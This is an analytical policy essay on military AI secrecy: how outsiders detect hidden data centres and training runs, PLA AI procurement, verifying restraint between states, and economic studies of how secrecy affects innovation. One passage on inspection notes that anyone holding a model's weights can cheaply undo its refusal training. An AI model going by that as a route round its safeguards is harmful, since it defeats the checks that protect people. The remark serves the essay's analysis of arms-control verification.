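Satellites can photograph data centres, which need a lot of electricity and large cooling systems. The research group Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible in the pictures or, when it knows how many chips the site has, multiplies that number by the power each chip draws. It also uses building permits and company statements. To estimate the size of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, Epoch AI used news of SpaceX's requests to the local electricity utility and the company's filing with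 financial regulators.

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power available to its computers at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

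These estimates are rough. Epoch AI expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time, so New Carlisle probably has between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. They can also change quickly. *AI data centers updates* shows that Epoch AI cut its estimate for one Chinese site from the equivalent of 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 108,000 within two days in December 2026.

Chinese sites may be easier to find because their chips use more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, that is only 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest site by this measure. These figures imply that Horinger uses about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing.

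A government could hide its computers underground or spread them over several sites. Renting part of a commercial data centre would be easier and would also hide its work, because a photograph can show that a building holds computers but not whose work they are doing.

### Could a state hide a frontier training run?

A state would find it hard to hide a whole project to train a frontier model, but the final training run might fit in a fairly small building. About 14,000 Nvidia H100 chips, using roughly 20 megawatts, could have trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in three months. Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will reach 100 megawatts or more and says smaller ones are harder to find, so a government could have trained such a model in a building that outsiders would probably have missed.

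Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if recent trends hold, the largest AI training run in two years could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, about twice what the Colossus 2 data center has now. But better training methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, so a state could probably match a good model with less computing than the largest run uses.

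The rest of the project would be harder to hide than the final training run. Researchers have to run many experiments before that run, and these can use more computing than the run itself. The state would also need tens of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers, and hundreds of people whose former colleagues would wonder where they had gone. The project would probably come to light within a year or two.

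Outsiders might never discover a small tuned model. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to run Chinese open models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. These chips use about 20 kilowatts, a thousandth of the power in the Llama example. Outsiders know of this project only because the laboratory published its request.

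### People and missing papers

Someone using Flerov's method today would learn less from a lack of publications, because AI companies already withhold their best methods for commercial reasons. They would have to look for a change, such as a group of researchers who had published regularly and then all stopped at about the same time. Several well-known people leaving their jobs without naming a new employer would be another sign.

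A government that leaves such a team on a company's payroll can also let its members keep publishing on harmless subjects. The physicists working on fission in 1940 did not think to do this.

### Contracts and budgets

An army that buys from private companies has to tell them what it wants. Its requests can show which abilities it lacks, what it is willing to pay and how soon it needs the product, but not whether anyone delivered something that works.

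A state agency can make a purchase harder to spot by inviting only cleared suppliers to bid, or by including a sensitive item in a contract for routine work. In late 2022 a Chinese signals intelligence unit in Nanjing signed a construction contract worth about $354,000. The Wire China found that the contract also required the builder to supply four Nvidia workstations.

A sharp rise in a budget line may reveal a new programme, but a government can give the line a vague name or move it to a classified part of the budget. In the United States, journalists have sometimes obtained contract documents by suing for them.

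### Leaks and spies

A leak can reveal how well a system works and what it is for, which a photograph cannot. But the source may be mistaken or deliberately spreading false information, as American officials did about stealth aircraft, so analysts compare leaks with other evidence. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, for example, checks the technical claims in a leaked transcript from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek against published papers, supply-chain data and engineering estimates.

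Governments learn more from spies but rarely publish the evidence. In November 2026 two US House committees reported that people linked to a Chinese military cyber unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of the AI company Zhipu several times. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees inferred from this, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact. They did not say what the visitors discussed, so an ordinary reader cannot tell whether the visits were secret collaboration or sales meetings.

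### What analysts have learned about China's military

China's government usually restricts information about sensitive military technology, but the PLA has published thousands of requests to companies. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to help find and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves and checked the original Chinese.

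The PLA asked for systems that would combine intelligence from many sensors, predict political events, find ships and submarines, and make or detect fake videos. It also requested software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another request, for testing encryption, mentioned a cipher that was probably one Japan's government used until 2013. This suggests that the PLA may want to read old messages it has already intercepted.

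Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was this open partly because it wanted to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. It seems to be reaching them. CSET examined 2,857 AI contract awards from the same two years and found 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of them were firms that reported no state ownership, although state firms and defence-linked research institutes still dominated the top winners.

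Most of the PLA's requests were for small, quick projects, often lasting three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. They are good evidence of what the PLA was openly experimenting with, but not of what it bought in secret. Probasco and colleagues do not know which projects succeeded.

The PLA also wants commercial language models. McFaul and Bresnick found an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, answer questions and analyse flight paths. IANS describes a May 2026 notice requiring models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to run on a military network without internet access. As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories, not the government. The Chinese armed forces seem to be doing much the same as the Pentagon, running commercial products on closed military networks.

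Military researchers have also described their work in journals and patents. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 such documents. Many describe distillation, training a small model on a stronger model's answers. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Others shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone that could keep working after losing its radio link. Satellites cannot find small models like these, and outsiders learned of them because the researchers published their work.

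Military writing is also evidence of what officers believe. The PLA's newspaper has promised that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026) doubts in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that this promise can last. In CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Chinese defence experts worry about poor data, weak testing standards and AI that is not trustworthy enough for war. Armies write partly to persuade their own officers, so a confident article may only show what the leadership wants them to think. Public doubts are more convincing because the experts gain little from airing them.

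### The sources are closing

The 9,000 requests are sensitive and no longer online, so Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual ones and ask readers with questions to contact them. This makes the best public study of Chinese military AI hard for others to check.

Access to other Chinese sources has narrowed too. MERICS (2024), a German research institute on China, listed several losses:

- CNKI, the main academic database, partly suspended its service to foreign subscribers.
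- Two databases of company information shut out foreign users.
- The financial data provider Wind cut foreign access from 2022.
- The Supreme People's Court published 63 per cent fewer verdicts.

The company databases matter because analysts use them to find out who owns a military supplier.

*Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (Messingschlager, 2026) dates the CNKI suspension to April 2023 and notes reports that access had returned by April 2024. But newer barriers have appeared. *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, 2026) cites a February 2026 study in which more than half of Chinese government websites did not load from abroad. About 10 per cent seemed to block foreigners deliberately. Another 40 per cent timed out, which the researchers blamed largely on bottlenecks and limits on cross-border traffic. Li writes for The Epoch Times, which fiercely opposes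 the Chinese government, so the 10 per cent is a safer measure of deliberate blocking than the larger figure.

Anonymous sources told Fox News that Chinese officials had tightened access because they were alarmed by how much American analysts had learned from public information. This is plausible, and if true, it means good open-source research can lead governments to close the sources it relies on. Green and Long's tests also apply here. An analyst who publishes a way of finding secret projects shows the government what to hide.

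The closures make trends hard to interpret. If analysts find fewer military AI projects in 2027, the PLA may have started fewer, or it may have stopped advertising them. Flerov faced the same problem when fission papers disappeared from the journals, but he knew that physicists had not lost interest in fission.

### Where the estimates conflict

Analysts disagree on how many AI purchases the PLA makes. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) found 1,617 "smart" or "intelligence" tenders among 850,000 military records since 2020, far fewer than the 9,000 requests that Probasco and colleagues at CSET found in two years. Datenna searched for two Chinese keywords, while CSET also counted items such as robots, data labelling and chips. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI contracts among 66,000 records from 2020. That study counted signed equipment contracts,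 while the later CSET study counted requests, so the two figures do not show that the PLA's interest grew 26-fold.

Analysts also disagree about whether the PLA depends on American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, though they cannot tell how much the PLA uses. Huang wants permission to sell to China, so the requests deserve more weight than his opinion. Both sides could still be partly right, since many of the requests also require Chinese technology.

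China's chip production capacity limits how large a secret project could be. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could produce tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if it made nothing else on its advanced lines. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

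Memory may explain the difference. An AI chip needs very fast memory as well as a processor, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these estimates put Huawei's computing output at about 1/200 of Nvidia's, which fits the Council's claim. If they are right, a secret Chinese frontier project would have to take scarce chips from companies such as DeepSeek, whose customers might notice.

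The size of the American lead is also in dispute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the committee on China, argues that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. Its main evidence is that a Zhipu model of September 2026 could build software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. On that evidence, the gap is five months, only one month less than the earlier assumption. Because the Zhipu model is public, its performance doesn't show whether the PLA has a better one.

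### Can a state prove that it is hiding nothing?

A state can prove that it has a weapon by demonstrating it, but it has no similar way to prove that it lacks one. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons without keeping records and could not convince the United States that they were gone. An AI model would be even harder to rule out, because a copy fits on a few disks.

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it did so by limiting its AI systems, rivals would have to believe that the systems they know about cannot or will not help with such an attack, and that there are no others.

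Checking a known model is difficult because anybody who has its weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests, so inspectors would have to confirm that nobody had altered it since the last test. Ruling out unknown models might require tracking large amounts of computing across the whole country. The 14,000 chips in the Llama example have little more than 1 per cent of the computing power at Colossus 2, so even inspectors who accounted for 98 per cent of that site could overlook them.

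One of Patell and Guest's proposals is to change the rules for special access programmes. The Pentagon could stop granting "waived" status to programmes for weapons derived from AI, so that more members of Congress would know about them. It could also promise to use such weapons only in response to aggression, and send the official in charge of defence policy to discuss them with rivals. These steps would be cheap and not open any laboratory to foreigners. But they would work only if China trusted Congress to object, and the new rules might convince China that the United States was about to build such weapons.

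Another proposal is to leave something valuable with a third party. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The logic resembles Fearon's. A promise is believable only if a government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. An aggressive government would willingly accept a loss that it would bear whatever it did later, because doing so would give it time to prepare.

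Patell and Guest admit that this plan is far outside current policy. The gains from dominating the world might be much larger than the value of any chips, and an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force. The host's physical access to machines running American models would also give its spies an excellent opportunity.

Inspections can also expose more than they are meant to check. To confirm that a model cannot design a weapon, an inspector has to test it at length and so learns what it can do. Records of what a data centre has trained can reveal the training methods, and a tour of the building would help a saboteur. The damage is worse for a clandestine capability, because an inspector who understands it well enough to verify it may also know how to defeat it. For much the same reason, Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of the agency that protected him.

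Arms-control engineers have built prototype instruments that measure a nuclear warhead and show the inspector only a pass or a fail, without revealing its design. AI inspectors could similarly count chips and measure electricity use without looking at the models. Two governments could use these measurements to limit each other's largest training runs if they found all the big sites, but they would still miss a laboratory with sixteen chips and a copy of somebody else's model.

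## What does secrecy do to innovation?

Secrecy slows down inventors who would have built on the hidden work, and it drives some small firms out of the field. It can also keep a technology out of print for a few years, as intended. The best evidence comes from patents, because the US Patent Office has kept thousands of inventions secret and later released them, so economists can trace what happened next. How much this evidence applies to AI depends on how long AI secrets last and whether the inventor meant to publish.

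### The secret patents of the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1945 the Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, traced 8,475 of them in the archives of three wartime agencies and found that 6,353 of the applications had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret for much longer.

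Comparing secret inventions with public ones would mislead, because officials picked the important ones for secrecy. The secret patents eventually received about 2.5 more citations from later patents than others of the same type and year, against an average of 4.6. Gross instead used the end of the programme. The Patent Office lifted nearly all the orders at once on 30 November 1945, so how long an invention stayed secret depended mostly on when its inventor had applied. An order delayed a patent filed in 1940 by about two and a half years, but barely delayed one filed in 1945.

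Gross also compared the secret patents with 13,131 that officials had considered for secrecy but left public. If both groups had shown the same pattern, the likely cause would have been their sensitive subjects rather than the secrecy.

Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field tended to leave it. For each firm and field, Gross calculated the share of wartime applications that the government made secret, then checked whether the firm filed any patent in that field in each five-year period before and after the war. The table compares a firm whose wartime applications in a field all became secret with one that had almost none made secret. It gives the percentage-point difference in their chances of patenting there, relative to any difference in 1930–34.

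| Group of firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Small (fewer than 20 patents before 1940) | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| Large | −22* | −18* | −18* |
| Without a wartime research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With a wartime research contract | +12* | +9* | +3* |

\* Too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

Secrecy hurt large firms less than small ones, probably because large firms had other projects to turn to. Firms doing research for the war effort had a government customer for their inventions, and they could sometimes get permission to share those inventions with other contractors. A small firm without a contract could neither sell its invention nor talk about it. Some of these firms stopped patenting altogether.

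The estimate for small firms may be too high. Every firm in the sample had at least one secrecy order, so a firm that filed a single patent in a field during the war counts as 100 per cent secret in that field. A firm that filed only once was probably less committed to the field anyway. The gap between heavily and lightly affected small firms had also begun to appear in 1935–39, although this could be due to chance.

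A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing but keeping its inventions as trade secrets. Gross doubts that this explains the result, because large firms can usually switch to trade secrets more easily and would have reacted more strongly than small ones if it did. The argument is reasonable, but patent records cannot show whether firms kept inventing in secret.

Secrecy also reduced follow-on invention. Patent examiners cite earlier patents that resemble a new one, so citations give a rough count of the inventions that followed. Gross compared each secret patent with public ones from the same field and year. Relative to those public patents, secret patents filed in 1945 by firms without war contracts were about 13 percentage points (about 15 per cent) more likely ever to be cited than those filed in 1940. This pattern did not appear among patents that officials had considered for secrecy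 but left public, or among war contractors' secret patents.

Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and the gap later closed. So inventors did eventually find the hidden work, but the improvements they would have made in those years never appeared. The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so the earliest ones are missing from the data. Gross therefore ran a second test that does not depend on citations, tracking new technical words in patent titles, and got a similar result.

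### Sales and publications

To find out whether secrecy delayed sales, Gross searched five editions of the product catalogue of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Of these terms, 45 first appeared in secret patents.

| Catalogue | Terms from public patents (of 527) | Terms from secret patents (of 45) |
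|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 40 | 2 |
| 1944 | 50 | 0 |
| 1946 | 59 | 1 |
| 1949 | 61 | 3 |
| 1955–56 | 81 | 6 |

If secret and public terms had been equally likely to appear in 1944, about four of the 45 secret terms would have appeared, and the chance of finding none would have been about 1 per cent. By the mid-1950s the two groups appeared at nearly the same rate, so the secrecy orders seem to have delayed these products rather than prevented them.

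The evidence is still thin because it covers one company's catalogues and the result comes mainly from terms in other firms' patents. Du Pont may have been unable to license or buy those inventions, or somebody else may have sold a substitute. The effect also faded in one version of the test that allowed for scanning errors in the old catalogues.

The orders seem to have kept ideas out of print. Gross tracked 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, including "radar" and "penicillin", in the text of other patents and in Google's scanned books. Before 1945, use of the words from secret patents grew no faster than use of the others, but it jumped after the orders ended and stayed higher. Military classification covered many of the same subjects, so secrecy orders alone cannot explain the difference. A word's absence from books is also weak evidence of what foreign governments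 knew, since Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb project while it was secret.

Gross could not establish whether the programme slowed American technology as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing faster than others before the war and kept growing afterwards, apart from a dip in 1946–48 that might reflect demobilisation. Heavy government spending in those fields may have hidden the damage, or the damage may have been small compared with other changes at the time.

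### Secrecy orders in peacetime

The Second World War was unusual, so evidence from later secrecy orders is a useful check. In *Do patents enable disclosure?* (2024), de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri studied inventions that US inventors tried to patent between 1982 and 2000 and that the government kept secret for at least three years.

Inventors cannot cite a secret invention, so the economists studied the older public patents on which the secret inventions had built. Suppose two antenna patents from 1980 had each received three citations by 1985. An invention based on the first then receives a secrecy order, while an invention based on the second becomes public. If secrecy holds back other inventors, research building on the first patent should grow more slowly. The economists compared 505 older patents that secret inventions had built on with 1,244 that public inventions had built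 on, matched by field, year and number of citations up to the secrecy order.

The first group received about 41 per cent fewer citations while the orders were in force. Counting up to five years after publication, the shortfall was 45 per cent, so the research did not catch up after the secrets became public. A statistical method better suited to small counts gives shortfalls of 29 and 33 per cent, which could well be closer to the true figures.

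Three further results make it more likely that secrecy was the cause:

- Orders that lasted less than a year had no measurable effect. The Patent Office did not then publish applications until it granted them, which typically took about two years, so these orders hid nothing that would otherwise have been public.
- Citations also fell in fields that never received secrecy orders, and among firms that did no research for the Pentagon. This counts against the possibility that defence firms made the follow-on inventions and hid them too.
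- The loss came from inventors more than 500 kilometres away. Those nearby probably learned about the ideas in other ways.

A change in American law tested the effect of reducing secrecy. From late 2000 the Patent Office published most applications 18 months after filing, without waiting until it granted a patent. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed earlier publication, arguing that it would discourage invention. CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation* reports that patenting and research spending rose instead.

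These findings all concern secrecy that the government or the patent system imposes. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to firms that choose secrecy, and they cite evidence that stronger legal protection for trade secrets can increase private research spending.

### Letting firms suggest what to build

Military secrecy also limits who can offer ideas. The US Air Force gives small firms research contracts through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. In the usual competition, officials specify what they want, such as a way to "Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 the Air Force added "Open" competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the service might need.

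*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won a contract with firms that narrowly lost. Three evaluators scored each proposal separately, and the budget determined how many won, so firms just above and just below the cutoff should have been very similar. The sample included 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a contract before.

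Winning an Open award raised a firm's chance of winning a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, attracting venture capital by 12 points, and obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award improved none of these, even though it paid about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for an Open award. It mainly made the firm more likely to win another small-business award.

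The Open competitions attracted younger firms, but that does not explain the whole difference. Among 507 firms that applied to both kinds of competition, the Open awards still did much better. Conventional competitions with looser specifications also led to more patents than those with narrow ones. One of the economists worked for the Air Force, though the scoring rule leaves little room for bias in the comparison.

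The programme contains no classified projects, so the study examines how governments ask for ideas rather than secrecy itself. An Open competition may reveal less than a conventional one, because a rival can learn what the Air Force lacks from a detailed specification. Secrecy becomes a problem at the next step, when a firm without security clearances needs to know how pilots would use its product.

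The big defence contractors have also become less inventive relative to similar firms, as measured by patents weighted by later citations. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary of the Air Force study by its authors, the six largest contractors and the companies they later bought were about 15 per cent ahead of similar firms in 1976 and between 15 and 40 per cent behind by 2019. Mergers are one likely cause. Secrecy could also explain part of the decline, since classified work that nobody patents does not appear in the figures.

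### Work inside a compartment

Secrecy also makes a programme more expensive to run. *Security Classification of Information* lists the staff who classify documents, background investigations, guarded buildings and the extra cost of making hardware in them. Secrecy probably does more harm by keeping people in the programme from talking to one another, but this is much harder to measure.

Suppose ten teams work on related problems. Any of the 45 pairs of teams might notice a shared mistake or a useful result. If a security officer splits the teams into two compartments of five, only 20 pairs can still talk. With five compartments of two, only five can. The teams lose most of their chances to learn that another team has already solved their problem, so some will solve it again. Secrecy can also keep allies from sharing their work, as it did when Tommy Flowers, the designer of Colossus, visited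 the builders of ENIAC.

A Defense Science Board (1970) task force on secrecy concluded that classifying technical information may do more harm than good by stifling criticism and review. The board advises the Pentagon, and the task force's members included Edward Teller, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb. The task force judged special access limits "more likely than not to seriously impede difficult technical programs" and thought the Pentagon could classify perhaps 90 per cent less technical information. These are expert opinions, not measurements, but Teller and his colleagues had worked in secret programmes and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

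Secrecy can also harm the people who use a weapon. Early in the Second World War, American submarines carried the Mark 14 torpedo, which could use a secret magnetic device, the Mark 6 exploder, to set off the charge. According to Hackaday's *The Mark 14 Torpedo* (2020), the Navy never printed the exploder's manual and kept the original in a safe. In combat, crews found that torpedoes blew up too early or ran too deep, but the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance dismissed their reports. The secrecy meant to protect the exploder from enemies also hid its faults from the officials responsible for it. Secrecy was not the only cause, since the bureau had also tested the weapon too little, partly to save money.

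### What secrecy can buy

The task force recommended keeping research and early development open and classifying a weapon as it neared production. By then, detailed drawings would help a rival most, and critics would already have had a chance to find basic errors. The task force also accepted keeping unfixed weaknesses secret. It added that an advance gained through secrecy would be temporary unless another followed.

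How long such a lead lasts is uncertain. The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year for vital information. Those figures look too low for codebreaking, where IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis to themselves for about sixteen years. A state that can hold a lead for that long may reasonably accept slower progress elsewhere.

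A state can also pay for work that no market would support, such as building Colossus in 1943. A defence ministry can take bigger risks than a private investor, and a firm that succeeds may win very large orders. Gross's results suggest that this money matters, since firms with war contracts kept patenting in their fields despite the secrecy orders. After the war, though, openness may have done more for innovation. The task force claimed that the American lead in microwave electronics and computers grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research.

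### How far the evidence applies to AI

AI secrets probably do not last long enough to cause the losses that the patent studies found. Those losses came from secrecy orders that lasted years, whereas leads in commercial AI seem to last months. AI knowledge spreads through open-weight models, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how it also spreads through open research, security breaches and people changing jobs. The paper cites a finding that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China.

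A short delay might still matter, because AI researchers build on new results within weeks. If an idea normally leads to improvements every two months, the field could miss six rounds of improvements when it is hidden for a year, unless somebody else discovers it in the meantime. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI. The finding that distant inventors lost most suggests that distant AI researchers would too. Researchers in San Francisco may hear about a hidden method from former colleagues, while a university team elsewhere has to wait for a paper.

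The patent evidence also depends on the inventor having wanted to publish. Many AI companies already keep their methods secret, so a government secrecy order would take less from the public. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view on what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Interviewees also mentioned pressures toward disclosure, including the need for revenue, leaks and a habit of boasting. Companies could sell a weaker version and keep the full one.

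The closest match to Gross's small firms would be a start-up or university group with no government contract that planned to release its model's weights and then received an order forbidding the release. The researchers might well give up that line of work. A large laboratory with a Pentagon contract is a poor match, because it can hide the military version and continue to sell the commercial one. Secrecy about a model tuned on classified satellite images probably also does little harm to civilian research, since outsiders lack the images and can still study the underlying model.

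The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, but they blocked sales, as the wartime orders seem to have done for chemicals. A longer restriction would do harm beyond lost revenue. The Air Force study suggests that firms find uses for a technology that officials have not thought of, and they can't do that without access to the model.

Compartments will probably cause much the same trouble with AI as with torpedoes, because the trouble comes from how people are organised. If the Pentagon puts frontier models into special access programmes, as it plans to, each programme may have to discover the same faults separately. Commercial models have one advantage over the Mark 6 exploder, because millions of customers have already used them and complained about their mistakes. But a military unit that trained on the public version would not discover any faults introduced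 by secret tuning.

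## Who gains from secret technology, and who from technology that is sold?

When a state keeps a technology secret, the state and the few firms it has cleared to build it gain first. The public may gain protection immediately, but it usually gets the technology itself years later or never. A technology that companies sell reaches anyone who can pay, often within months, and rivals can buy or copy it too. Military AI combines the two, because the Pentagon buys commercial models and uses them in secret.

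### The gains group by group

The comparison below generalises from cases such as Colossus, the transistor and the frontier models of 2026. Individual technologies will differ.

| Group | Gain from secret technology | Gain from technology on sale | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Exclusive use while the secret lasts | The same product as everyone else, at once | Taxpayers, who fund all of a secret project but only part of a commercial one |
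| Cleared contractors | Orders with few competitors, from the start | Bigger markets, more competition | Taxpayers, and firms without clearances |
| AI companies | Small contracts, military data, influence | Most of their income, from the day of release | Customers and, for now, investors |
| Allies | Whatever the owner decides to share | The product itself, unless export controls stop it | The owner, whose lead shrinks |
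| Rivals | Nothing until they spy, copy or rediscover | A product to buy or imitate, often within months | The state whose lead they erode |
| Other businesses | Supply orders now, the technology late or never | Immediate use | Competitors that adopt it later |
| Consumers | Protection now, products late or never | Immediate use, often free | Taxpayers for secret work, paying users and investors for commercial work |
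| Workers | Secure jobs for a cleared few | Higher output for some | Workers whose tasks the technology takes over |
| People it is used on | Usually nothing | A public version they can at least test | They do, through errors, surveillance or injury |

A state that hides a technology is usually its only buyer and may have only one possible seller, so taxpayers have little protection against a high price. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns on civil liberties, gives the example of the spare-parts maker TransDigm. Between 2017 and 2019, TransDigm avoided showing the Pentagon its costs on 95 per cent of its contracts and made $20.8 million in excess profits. These were ordinary purchases, and officials who buy a secret system have even fewer prices to compare. Congress has also exempted firms that do not usually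 work for the military from the rule requiring them to disclose their costs, which helps newcomers from the technology industry.

Allies get secret technology only when its owner chooses to share it, as when Britain gave the United States the cavity magnetron. They can buy commercial technology, but the June 2026 export controls cut off Anthropic's customers in friendly countries along with everyone else. Rivals also benefit when technology is sold openly. Chinese military researchers trained a model on the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they could not have done if OpenAI had kept GPT-3.5 secret.

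Businesses and consumers gain most from open sale, because competition pushes prices down and buyers find uses that the inventor missed. Secret work also uses commercial ideas. After the attacks of September 2001, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, wondered whether the payments company's fraud-detection software could find terrorists, and he helped start Palantir. All branches of the US armed forces now buy Palantir's software. The company has also sold predictive policing tools to local police, and it built a system for the Department of Homeland Security that reports on people the department might detain or deport. Police or immigration officers may therefore use a military technology on ordinary people before those people can buy any version of it.

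Secret work gives cleared staff secure jobs, but they may wait decades for any credit, as the builders of Colossus did. Commercial AI lets some workers do more and takes over the tasks of others, and whether the gains outweigh the losses is still disputed.

The people a military system watches or targets gain least. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in China, reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in May 2026 that Palantir's Maven system had supported strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley said the tools helped the armed forces "make better decisions, faster". If they also make strikes more accurate, they spare some civilians, but outsiders have no error rates from which to judge whether they do.

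On 28 February 2026, an explosion at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 165 people. Public evidence does not show whether AI played a part. To find out, investigators would need to know whether the target information was out of date and whether a model had affected the target's priority, but that information is on classified networks. Toh and Ayoub report clearer cases from Gaza, where inaccurate AI-generated intelligence contributed to Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians.

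### How GPS became public

GPS is the best-known military technology that the public now uses every day. The Pentagon began the programme in 1973 to guide ships, aircraft and weapons, and launched the first satellite in February 1978. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver calculates its own position from how long the signals take to arrive.

GPS satellites sent a precise signal for the armed forces and a coarser one that anybody could receive. In September 1983, after the Soviets shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed off course, President Reagan announced that civilian aircraft would be able to use GPS free of charge. The full system came into operation in 1995. Since 1990, the armed forces had deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, which limited its accuracy to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice on 2 May 2000,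 and civilian accuracy improved to about 20 metres overnight.

Civilians waited 22 years after the first launch for a GPS signal accurate enough to distinguish one street from the next. Since then the gains have spread widely, because American taxpayers pay for the satellites and anybody can use them. The armed forces also gained from the civilian market. During the 1991 Gulf War they were short of military receivers, so they bought thousands of commercial ones and temporarily turned off the deliberate errors in the civilian signal.

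GPS is weaker evidence about secrecy than it appears, because the public always knew the system existed and the government withheld only its best performance. It is also the most successful release of its kind, and nobody can count the useful military technologies that were never released. Russia, China and the European Union did not fully trust the arrangement, and each runs its own navigation satellites rather than rely on a signal that Washington could degrade again.

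### What defence research does for private research

Defence research can help people even if the government never releases the resulting weapon. Economists call this a spillover, a benefit that reaches people or firms who did not pay for the research.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, measured one kind of spillover, using data on industries in the mostly rich countries of the OECD and on firms in France. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, firms in that industry raised their own research spending by 5 to 6 per cent on average. At that rate, if a government spends $100 million a year on research in an industry and firms spend $200 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead firms to add $10 million to $12 million.

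Cause was hard to establish because governments may fund industries that are already growing. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in defence research, which depend largely on wars and politics. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank that favours public support for technology, points to the sharp rise in defence research across the OECD after 2001. ITIF was describing an early draft of the study that put the effect at 4.3 per cent, so the exact figure should not be given much weight.

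Moretti and colleagues also found that productivity grew as a result, and that firms in the same industry in other countries increased their research too. A country's defence spending therefore partly benefits its allies and rivals.

The estimate cannot show what happens when the research is classified, because it is based only on spending and treats a project that leads to published papers the same as an equally expensive one whose results stay secret. A firm with a classified contract may still hire engineers and buy equipment that help it make civilian products. Secrecy probably does more damage to spillovers between firms, since the patent studies found that inventors elsewhere stopped building on hidden work. The public might also gain very little from the extra private spending if firms are mainly preparing to win the next defence contract.

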